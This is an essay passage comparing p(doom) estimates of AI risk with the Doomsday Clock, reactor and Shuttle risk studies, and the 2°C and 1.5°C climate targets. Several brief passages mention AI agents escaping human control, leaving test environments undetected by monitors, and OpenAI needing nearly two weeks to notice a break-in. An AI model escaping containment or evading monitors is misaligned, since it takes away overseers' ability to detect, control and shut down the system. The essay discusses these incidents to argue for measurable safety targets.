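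For a quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, consulted scientists and officials in many countries and decided when to move the clock's hands. He first moved them in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The Bulletin's board took over after he died in 1973. According to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*, a vote in 2008 restructured the old board into the present body of that name. This body consults a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

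Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, how the board reaches its decision, and he declined to give specifics. The physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, gave more detail in an interview with Shapira (2026) and said, "There's no math involved." Each group of specialists writes a paper on the danger it covers and presents it to the others. The board then asks whether the past year made things better or worse, and talks until it agrees on a time.

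The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* gives reasons for the changes to the Clock's setting. The Bulletin's *A new era* (2023) reprints the editorial that announced the largest change, in 1991, when the Bulletin moved the hand from ten to 17 minutes to midnight, outside the quarter-hour that Langsdorf had drawn.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
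| 1947 | 7 minutes | The artist liked how it looked |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty against most kinds of nuclear test |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test and, for the first time, climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Failing arms control, climate change and disinformation |
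| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and collapsing cooperation |

The Doomsday Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and now stands at 85 seconds, one-twelfth of that time, but nobody at the Bulletin claims that the world is twelve times as dangerous. In *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a 2018 interview in The New Republic, Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Bulletin's sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" and advised readers to look at the direction of a move and ignore the exact time. He also admitted that the steps shrink near midnight because people want some room left before doomsday. In 2025 the Bulletin moved the hands by one second.

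Shapira urged Holz to publish a table that translates the Clock into probabilities. Holz gave his own p(doom), which he defined as the chance that civilisation ends from any cause within roughly a century. He thought 30 to 50% most likely and would be shocked if it were below 20%. If 85 seconds stands for 40%, the probability at seven minutes depends on the conversion rule. It is 8% if risk is inversely proportional to the time left, or 26% if every second counts equally and 17 minutes stands for no risk. The Bulletin has given no reason to prefer either rule, and many others are possible.

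The main difference between the Clock and p(doom) is that p(doom) can be used in calculations. A guess of 10% may be bad, but Gowers could multiply a change in it by the world's population, and Jones could put it into a model of public spending. Neither calculation is possible with a four-second change on the Clock. Holz wants to replace the Clock's present method with a "doomsday equation" and has started to write down its terms. He finds that each danger looks manageable alone, but that even weak links between them change the total radically.

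### Thirteen days at seven minutes

The Clock stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, though President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that the Clock didn't change because too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and signed the test ban, and in 1963 Rabinowitch moved the hands back to 12 minutes. Anyone who followed only the Clock would think the world grew steadily safer between 1960 and 1963.

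Rabinowitch gave a better explanation, writing that the Clock reflected basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle. On this view, the crisis revealed a danger that already existed, and the treaty reduced it. A p(doom) ought to work the same way. Someone who had thought properly about AI agents before the summer of 2026 would have expected some of them to escape and had little reason to change their estimate when it happened.

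The board has since drifted from Rabinowitch's rule. It moved the hands in 2023 largely because of the war in Ukraine, and Holz says it now assesses the past year. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that the Clock was further from midnight in 1962 than in the far calmer year of 2007. His comparison is unfair if the setters meant different things in those years. But then readers can't compare any two distant years, even though the Bulletin invites them to whenever it announces that the Clock is closer to midnight than ever.

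### What midnight stands for

For its first sixty years, the Clock was about nuclear war. The board first considered climate change in 2007, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The board now also weighs biological threats and "disruptive technologies", chiefly AI.

A clock suits nuclear war, which could be over within an hour of the first launch, better than it suits global warming, which has no such moment. In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017), a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, doubts that cyberattacks or climate change belong on the same clock as nuclear war, and thinks combining them has muddled the message. Combining them also hides changes in the individual risks. If governments signed a good arms treaty in a year when emissions soared, the board that sets the clock might not move the hands, and the public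 would hear that nothing had changed.

Holz replies that the dangers can't be separated. Drought could drive millions of people from their homes and lead to a war, which might become nuclear. If an AI system in a nuclear chain of command malfunctioned and started a war, he asks, would the cause be nuclear weapons or AI? Anyone who gives a p(doom) for AI has to answer that question too, and hardly anyone explains how they answered it. Holz's point supports describing the links between dangers more than it supports combining them into a single clock time.

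The AI section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) covers software that advises commanders on nuclear weapons, the design of new pathogens, and deepfakes, but doesn't mention AI that escapes human control. When Shapira pressed him, Holz agreed that the board may not list this danger explicitly, but said that the board did discuss it. His own estimate of the risk by 2050 was 10 to 20%, with large uncertainty. That matches Hinton's well-known range, but readers couldn't have inferred it from "85 seconds". Two years earlier Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, had said that the Bulletin was not yet convinced AI was an existential risk. The board may have become more worried about AI since then, but the Clock can't show this, because the four-second change also reflected Russia, China and the climate.

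### A picture and its caption

Rabinowitch said the Bulletin's purpose was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality" (quoted in Salon's *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor*). In security studies, to "securitize" a problem is to persuade people that it threatens their survival and therefore deserves exceptional measures. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, treats each forward move of the Clock's hands as an attempt to do this, and each backward move as an attempt to undo it. The Bulletin's scientists claimed to speak for the whole world, whereas a government usually invokes the survival of its own state.

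In Vuori's account, the scientists appealed to reason in their written arguments and to feeling with the picture. He doubts that a picture without accompanying words could make something a security matter unless institutions already treated it as one. The history of the Clock fits this view, since governments had armies and ministries devoted to nuclear weapons long before most people had seen the drawing. The history of p(doom) fits it too, since Cruz repeated Musk's figure on television only after Coxon's warning.

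Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, thinks the Clock has done harm by teaching people a false history. Experts, he argues, have long assumed that the number of nuclear-armed states must keep rising. Their forecasts were persistently too pessimistic, and they tended to forget the countries that gave up their weapons or never built any. The Clock helps maintain this belief because new nuclear states are one reason its hands are moved forward. In the early 1990s, some members of the Bulletin's governing body proposed a different symbol, but their colleagues rejected the idea. Pelopidas takes this as a sign of how strong the belief was.

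Attachment to a famous emblem would explain that refusal just as well, so the resets are better evidence for his case. The Bulletin moved the hands toward midnight when India tested a bomb in 1974, and again when India and Pakistan both held tests in 1998. It left them in place in 1993, when South Africa announced that it had dismantled its whole arsenal, which no country had done before, and its next move, in 1995, was toward midnight.

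Vaughan (2020), in *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency. Apocalypse Is Not Inevitable*, objects that because all clocks eventually reach twelve, this one makes catastrophe look like fate when it depends on political choices. The Bulletin does sometimes move the hands back, which weakens the objection, but seven of the eight backward moves came by 1991. Since then it has moved them forward twelve times and back once, by one minute in 2010, so readers under thirty-five have seen the clock move almost only toward midnight.

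Rühle similarly worries that a permanent emergency makes every gradual improvement look worthless. He cites an American professor who asked students to draw their own doomsday clocks. Many chose nine, ten or eleven o'clock. They considered nuclear weapons important, but they resented physicists for starting in the last fifteen minutes and had more faith in people's ability to cope. This is only a classroom anecdote, but it suggests that readers can notice when someone has chosen a scale for them.

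The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists answers that the Clock is not a forecast. It compares its board to a doctor who looks at test results, talks to the family, and then says what could happen if nobody treats the illness. In 2015 it answered the charge of political bias by saying that it had moved the hands away from midnight almost as often as towards it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. "Almost as often" was generous, since the hands had by then moved away from midnight eight times and towards it thirteen times. The Bulletin could have made a stronger case on party, because six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans.

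The Clock gets attention. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear policy, calls it probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, says in the same article that traffic to its website is rising, though she gives no figures. Cirincione worries that the measure loses its force so close to midnight, and asks what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean. The reporter, who had covered the Clock for ten years, admitted to feeling numb.

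Effects on policy are much harder to find. Émile Torres, who defends the Clock in Salon, concedes that it hasn't inspired large protests. The Kremlin did react with alarm to the January 2023 setting, and blamed the United States and NATO. The timing of the major arms treaties doesn't show that the Clock influenced them, since the Bulletin moved the hands back after governments had signed them. The Clock's most severe warning so far came on 27 January 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired within two weeks, and Holz says most people didn't notice.

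The Clock has one advantage over p(doom), which is that a single body sets it on a known date and publishes its reasons, along with the policies that would let it move the hands back. Readers can at least tell that the board is more worried than it was last year. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates doesn't show whether Amodei has become more worried.

### As rare as a meteorite

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a group led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was. No accident at an American nuclear power station had killed members of the public, so the group couldn't calculate the odds from past cases. Instead, it broke each possible accident into steps, such as whether the emergency cooling starts after a pipe breaks and, if it doesn't, whether the building contains the radioactive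 material. The group assigned each outcome a probability given the earlier ones, then multiplied the probabilities along each branch.

Carlsmith used the same arithmetic for AI. Rasmussen's group had maintenance records for pumps, valves and switches, some from other industries, but Carlsmith had to estimate all six of his probabilities by judgement.

The final Reactor Safety Study, published in October 1975, estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting per year of operation, and concluded that most such accidents would kill few people or none. Its executive summary compared reactors with more familiar dangers. It estimated that with a hundred reactors running, an accident would kill a thousand or more people about once in a million years, as rarely as a meteorite would.

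The study's headline number, the comparison with meteorites, was misleading because it counted only people who died soon after the accident. The worst accident in the study would also have caused tens of thousands of fatal cancers over the following decades. The full report gave those figures, but few people read its thousands of pages of appendices, and readers of the summary could hardly have detected the omission.

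Like Carlsmith's method, this one could also understate the risk if it missed a cause that made several things fail together. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails on 1 occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on 1 occasion in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a careless repair, the figure is about 1 in 900. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around some cables, which knocked out several safety systems at once. Rasmussen's group allowed for common causes, but nobody could be sure it had thought of all of them.

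The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the older agency, asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel reported in September 1978. It praised the method, but it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated its margins of error. It also found that the summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

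On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and nobody died in the accident.

Many people took this as proof that the odds had been nonsense. The real lesson is more limited. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 years between them. If the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 a year, the probability of at least one by that time was about 2%. If it was ten times higher, at 1 in 2,000, the probability was about 18%. The accident therefore favoured the higher rate by about nine to one. Since then American reactors have run for over 4,000 more years without another melt. The probability of that is about 82% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, which moves the odds back by a factor of six. (Operators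 also made their plants safer after 1979, so the later years aren't a clean test of the original figure.)

Operating experience could correct the study's estimate of how often cores melt, but it did not test the comparison with meteorites. Four thousand reactor-years is only forty years for a fleet of a hundred reactors, and the claim that had made the study famous covered a million years.

The method gained credibility after the affair. Rasmussen's group had warned that small leaks, equipment faults and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island was the kind of accident the group had warned about. Engineers now use such analyses mainly to find the weakest part of a plant, which they can do even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. In 1986 the regulator also adopted a numerical safety goal, whereas P(doom) has no comparable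 role in AI law. Under the 1986 goal, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face.

### One in a hundred thousand

NASA had been wary of such figures since the 1960s. By one often repeated account, General Electric calculated the chance of landing people on the moon and returning them safely at under 5%, and the agency's leaders decided that such numbers could do irreparable harm. Six of the seven attempts to land succeeded. NASA had good reason to distrust that calculation, but it then began the Space Shuttle programme without seriously calculating the risk.

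The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Price recounts that NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked NASA engineers and heard figures of about 1 in 100. He pointed out that on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for some 300 years and expect to lose only one. The managers' aim had come to be treated as an estimate. Feynman suspected that one reason was NASA's need to assure Congress that the Shuttle was safe in order to secure funding. Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger to help sales, whereas NASA, which also had something to sell, understated it.

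The flight record before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th mission could not have settled which estimate was right. At the engineers' 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%, so the earlier successes were nearly as likely on their figure as on the managers' 1 in 100,000. The managers had still taken those successes as reassurance. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, the second being *Columbia* in 2003. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

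The engineers were right, and the managers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study of AI, the two groups' estimates differed by more than a factor of a hundred, but there is no series of events like flights to test them against.

Even the engineers' figure was too low for the early missions. Towards the end of the programme, NASA's analysts reassessed the missions using thirty years of data and put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. If 1 in 10 is right, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights was 8%, and NASA had been very lucky without knowing it. Holz similarly thinks that if the Cold War were rerun many times, humanity would often fail to survive it, though he can't prove this because it happened only once.

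The most useful warning about *Challenger* contained no odds. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, wrote that the rubber seals in their joints could fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. According to Price, Thiokol first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. Boisjoly later testified that he was asked to quantify his concern and couldn't because he didn't have the data, and that he knew only that the cold took them "away from goodness".

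This story is uncomfortable for anyone who agrees with Kent that a warning needs odds. Boisjoly had identified the part that would fail, how it would fail and the condition that would cause it, and the people in charge could have acted on his warning by waiting for a warmer day. The demand for a number made his case look weaker than it was. By contrast, a p(doom) gives a number without identifying what would fail, how or under what conditions. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was closer to Boisjoly's warning, and fewer headlines carried it.

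AI companies could also collect figures like those Rasmussen's group had for pumps and valves, such as how often their agents leave a test environment, how often monitors miss it, and how long staff take to shut the agents down. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its break-in, and outsiders can compare that delay with the next one. Such records wouldn't yield a probability of extinction, because a system capable of causing it might fail in ways that no earlier system had. But engineers and regulators could correct these figures after each failure, as NASA corrected its odds after losing two Shuttles, whereas nobody could revise Hubinger's 10% after the event it describes.

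## The 2°C and 1.5°C climate targets

Climate negotiators also used a single number to represent a complicated danger, but they chose a limit instead of an estimate of how close disaster is. In 2010 governments agreed to limit global warming to less than 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and in 2015 they agreed to try for 1.5°C. Scientists can measure how close the world is to both limits, but people have still misread the targets in some of the same ways as p(doom).

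### From an economist's aside to a treaty

In the 1970s the Yale economist William Nordhaus remarked that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) calls this a tangential point in his papers. He also measured from the temperature of his own day, which was already slightly above the pre-industrial baseline of later targets. *2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) traces the number through decades of research papers and negotiating texts, and concludes that Nordhaus needed a figure for an economic model and was not judging how much warming people should accept.

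Two degrees was a convenient figure. Climate scientists had long compared their models by estimating how much the world would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and the usual estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.5°C. Around 1990, Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart proposed a "traffic light" for climate policy and set the threshold of danger at 2°C, mainly to illustrate a method. A 1990 report from the Stockholm Environment Institute also suggested a 2°C limit, but it warned that warming beyond 1°C might trigger rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems, which could have supported a more cautious limit of 1°C.

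The UN climate convention of 1992 committed countries to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. In 1996 the European Union's environment ministers, including Angela Merkel, chose 2°C of warming as the limit. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed to produce a binding treaty, but its closing accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and governments formally adopted the limit in Cancún a year later. At Paris in 2015 nearly 200 countries agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C", as quoted in Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C*, and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

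### Why temperature won

Cointe and colleagues explain this success by describing 2°C as a boundary object, something different groups could share while each used it in its own way. Modellers used it as a benchmark for comparing emission scenarios, and researchers studying climate damage used it to mark the point where several kinds of harm became serious. Diplomats could write it into a text without settling how much each country would cut its emissions.

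The 2°C target's vagueness helped it win acceptance. Negotiators had also considered a limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases, which scientists can measure more precisely. But such a limit comes closer to fixing how much carbon people may still emit, which someone then has to divide up. In the documents that Cointe and colleagues searched, both kinds of target became more common until about 2007, when 2°C pulled ahead. China had suggested energy efficiency as the benchmark, but China and other large emerging economies eventually accepted 2°C, partly because it gave them more flexibility.

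Governments also kept the 2°C target for thirteen years, even though meeting it came to require much deeper emissions cuts. In 1996 the European ministers paired 2°C with a carbon dioxide concentration below 550 parts per million, roughly double the pre-industrial level. By the time of the Copenhagen summit in 2009, experts mostly paired it with 450.

*Governing by targets* (Morseletto, Biermann and Pattberg, 2017) divides the history of the 2°C target into four phases: framing, consolidation and diffusion, adoption, and "disembeddedness". The target began as a largely European idea driven by science. More governments then accepted it, with little debate about what it would require of them. After the United Nations endorsed it, the target became "largely symbolic" because governments had not tied it to a shared plan or binding cuts. Morseletto and colleagues think the Paris Agreement may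 have made this permanent.

They give science a larger role in the target's origins than Cointe and colleagues do, who find no compelling scientific evidence behind its adoption. The two accounts are compatible if researchers first offered 2°C as an illustration and politicians later treated it as a finding.

### From degrees to tonnes

Thomas Stocker, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, praised the target as simple and easy to communicate. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office compared it to a speed limit. The safe speed on a road depends on the car, the driver and the weather, but nobody could enforce a separate limit for each journey.

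People can also use a temperature limit to estimate the maximum total carbon dioxide they can emit, known as a carbon budget. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues explain in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that this is because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, regardless of where or when. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

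Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, which leaves 0.13°C before 1.5°C. Suppose that changes in other pollutants, such as methane, will use up 0.07°C of this. Carbon dioxide can then add 0.06°C, and the budget is

0.06 / 0.45 × 1,000 billion ≈ 133 billion tonnes.

The 0.07°C is only an illustrative value, but the result is close to published estimates. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives a budget of 150 billion tonnes and expects the world to emit 43.3 billion this year. At that rate the budget will last

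150 / 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years.

If emissions fell to zero in a straight line, they would average half the present rate, so the budget would last about seven years, until late 2033. The Global Carbon Project had estimated a year earlier that the budgets from January 2026 were 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. By the same arithmetic, emissions would have to fall steadily to zero by about 2050 to stay within the 1.7°C budget and by about 2074 to stay within the 2°C budget.

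The size of a carbon budget depends on the chosen probability of staying below a temperature limit. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 30 billion for an 83% chance, and the world emits those 30 billion tonnes in about eight months. The 1.5°C target doesn't specify how much risk of failure to accept, so somebody has to choose. The estimates also change as scientists learn more. The 130 billion figure was the same as the year before, even though people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes since then, because a reassessment found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected.

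Dividing the budget between countries is harder still. Equal shares of 150 billion tonnes would be about 18 tonnes per person. The average American emits that much from fossil fuels in just over a year, and the average Indian in about eight years. No physical fact determines whether to use equal shares or a rule that counts past emissions. Project Syndicate's *Beyond the two degree target* called precise national budgets politically unfeasible, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own pledge.

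Governments did draw a simpler conclusion from the carbon budget, that emissions have to fall to about zero. According to *Reframing the climate debate* (Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf, 2023), only 24 countries had adopted or were considering a net-zero target at the end of 2018. Three years later the number was almost 150, and those countries produced 89% of the world's carbon emissions.

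Emissions also show some signs of progress. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. In 2015 Knutti and colleagues thought the world was on course for 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies, though that projection has barely changed in five years. The targets don't account for all of this progress, since solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper.

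### A political choice that looked like a finding

The Copenhagen Accord's phrase "the scientific view" was misleading. Knutti and colleagues point out that no scientific assessment had recommended 2°C or shown it to be safe. The IPCC isn't allowed to recommend targets. In their account, governments settled on a compromise between what seemed tolerable and what seemed achievable, and the public came to believe that scientists had discovered a boundary between safety and danger.

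Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of a single global boundary between safe and dangerous warming. Very hot days become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C, so harm rises steeply but without a sudden step at the target. Some places would also warm by up to 5°C in a world that is 2°C warmer on average. The researchers ask whether we can simply take a global average and accept that half of humanity will live dangerously, a question that more climate research can't answer.

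Christopher Shaw, a British social scientist, builds his book *The Two Degrees Dangerous Limit for Climate Change* (2015) around the argument that a single limit turned a question about values into a technical one. If experts already know where danger begins, the public can only discuss how to stay below that limit. But people can reasonably disagree about how much loss is tolerable, who should bear it and what they would give up to prevent it, and climate scientists have no special authority on these questions.

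The limit did not stop all such argument. Before Copenhagen, small island states demanded 1.5°C and Bolivia 1°C, and by 2015 more than a hundred countries supported 1.5°C. These countries were arguing about whose losses should count, and a rival number let them state their demand briefly. Shaw's complaint still has force, because he was concerned with people outside diplomacy, and diplomats had most of this argument among themselves.

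### What a government can control

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel published a comment in *Nature*, "Ditch the 2°C warming goal". They thought the number was too loosely connected to anything a government controls, because the planet's temperature also depends on other countries and on natural variation. They noted that surface temperatures had risen little since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat. In their view, a distant goal also let politicians appear to be acting when most had done little. They wanted governments to track several "vital signs" instead, including the carbon dioxide in the air and the heat in the oceans.

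The slowdown at the surface ended soon afterwards, which undermined Victor and Kennel's example but not their point about control. Knutti and colleagues compared temperature with other targets and still preferred it. Records of ocean heat are short, and ocean heat is largely unrelated to impacts on land. Greenhouse gas concentrations are easy to observe, but damage doesn't follow them closely. They agreed with Victor and Kennel, however, that the target had not produced the necessary cuts, and wrote that countries needed to agree on how to start, "not where to end".

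Part of this dispute may be a misunderstanding. In *Targets in International Climate Policy*, Otto and Held distinguish two intended roles of the 2°C target, as a precautionary decision about how much warming to risk under uncertainty and as a tool for getting governments to act. The target's defenders mostly judge it as a decision, while its critics mostly judge it as a tool. It could be a sensible decision and still fail to make governments act.

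### "12 years"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had requested in Paris. It found that 2°C would do considerably more damage than 1.5°C. For example, the world would lose 70 to 90% of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. To keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

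*The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". A few months later, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change, though she later said she hadn't meant it literally. In the IPCC's report, 2030 was a milestone on the way to one particular temperature limit, but in the popular version it became the date of the catastrophe. Headlines dropped the conditions from Christiano's p(doom) in much the same way.

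Myles Allen, one of the scientists who wrote the IPCC report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030. He wrote that climate change was already doing harm and that every half a degree mattered. A deadline can make people give up once it has passed, or distrust the next warning if the predicted disaster hasn't happened. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. The panel was well placed to do so because, as Asayama (2021) later put it, it sits at the centre of the global climate debate.

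The slogan may also have done some good. Net-zero targets began to spread rapidly just after the report came out, and Van Coppenolle and colleagues credit climate scientists and international campaign networks with a critical role. Nobody can separate the effect of "12 years" from the effects of the report, the school strikes or cheaper solar power. But campaigners who used the slogan had a policy to demand, because the same report specified how far emissions had to fall by 2030.

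### What happened at 1.5°C

The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Governments had not yet missed the Paris goal, because scientists judge it by average warming over about two decades. But Forster and colleagues find that human-caused warming has reached 1.37°C and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, it will reach 1.5°C in about five years.

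In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called exceeding the 1.5°C limit "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. In the programme's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting global emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' current pledges would cut them by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035.

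Officials have thus kept the number but turned it from a ceiling into a level to return to. Knutti and colleagues had noted in 2015 that nobody had settled which of these a temperature target was meant to be. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) is harsher about such changes, arguing that new models and promised technologies repeatedly let people reinterpret the goal, and that this ended in "policy prevarication". The plan to return to 1.5°C raises the same suspicion because it depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air. According to the Global Carbon Project, the amount that new methods currently remove in a year, not counting tree planting, offsets less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions.

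Still, it would be worse to abandon the target as soon as the world passes it. A peak of 1.8°C would do far less harm than the 2.7°C now projected, and governments that still aim for 1.5°C have a reason to keep the peak low.

### Why a probability is not a target

The world has warmed by 1.37°C and the limit is 1.5°C, so policymakers know what to aim for and how much more warming the limit allows. Hubinger's p(doom) of above 10% shows only what Hubinger believes. To base a policy on it, policymakers would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable and find out what would reduce it. People with similar p(doom) estimates can therefore build advanced AI or campaign to ban it without contradicting themselves.

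Failure is also easier to see with a temperature target than with a risk estimate. The UN could announce that the world would pass 1.5°C because scientists had measured the warming. But humanity's survival until 2036 wouldn't refute Hubinger's estimate, and if new laws cut the risk from 10% to 2%, no one could measure the change.

A probability can become a target once somebody sets the highest risk they will accept. Growiec and Prettner's hypothetical planner sets that limit at 0.28%, and climate policymakers set one when they choose between a 50% and an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C. But climate scientists calculate their percentages from temperature records and models that other people can check. A government that set a 0.28% limit for AI would have to rely on expert opinion, and the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study would have given opposite answers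 about whether the risk exceeded that limit.

### What an AI target would need

Knutti and colleagues set out the requirements for a good climate target. People must be able to connect it clearly to their goals, observe it accurately both now and in the past, understand how their actions change it, and explain it easily. Several quantities could serve as targets for AI, but each fails at least one of these requirements.

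| Possible target | Connection to catastrophe | Can outsiders measure it? | Do people know how to change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximum p(doom) | Direct | No | Only roughly |
| Computing power used in training | Loose, because small models can also be dangerous | Yes, from company records | Yes |
| Perplexity | Loose, because models can gain dangerous skills without predicting text better | Yes, with access to the model | Yes |
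| How long a company takes to notice that an agent has escaped | Closer for loss of control, but of little use against deliberate misuse | Only if companies report honestly | Largely |

None of these is a useful midpoint between what people do and the harm that follows, as temperature is. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide will cause and what effects that warming will have. AI researchers can't estimate how much a 10% cut in computing power would lower the risk of extinction. Jones had to guess at a similar figure for safety spending.

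AI risk also accumulates differently from carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so it makes sense to limit the global total, and a small country that cheats does little damage. A single AI system from one company might cause a catastrophe, so a limit on the industry's total or average risk would offer little protection. An AI target would have to bind even the most reckless developer.

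Governments can hope to bring warming back below 1.5°C after exceeding it, although this would not bring back extinct species. Humanity could not recover from its own extinction, so governments would have to set the limit for AI on something that happens well before the disaster, and agree beforehand on what a company must do when it reaches that limit. They would also need measurements they could trust. Most temperature records come from public agencies independent of the coal industry, whereas much of what outsiders know about escaped AI agents comes from the companies that built them.

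A modest target could meet most of these conditions. For example, governments might require every company to detect an escaped agent within an hour and to let independent inspectors test this without warning. OpenAI's delay of nearly two weeks would have missed this target. But a company that met it could still build a system too capable for its staff to stop, even if they noticed the escape at once. The company might advertise the system as safe because it had met the target, just as many people came to believe that 2°C of warming was safe.
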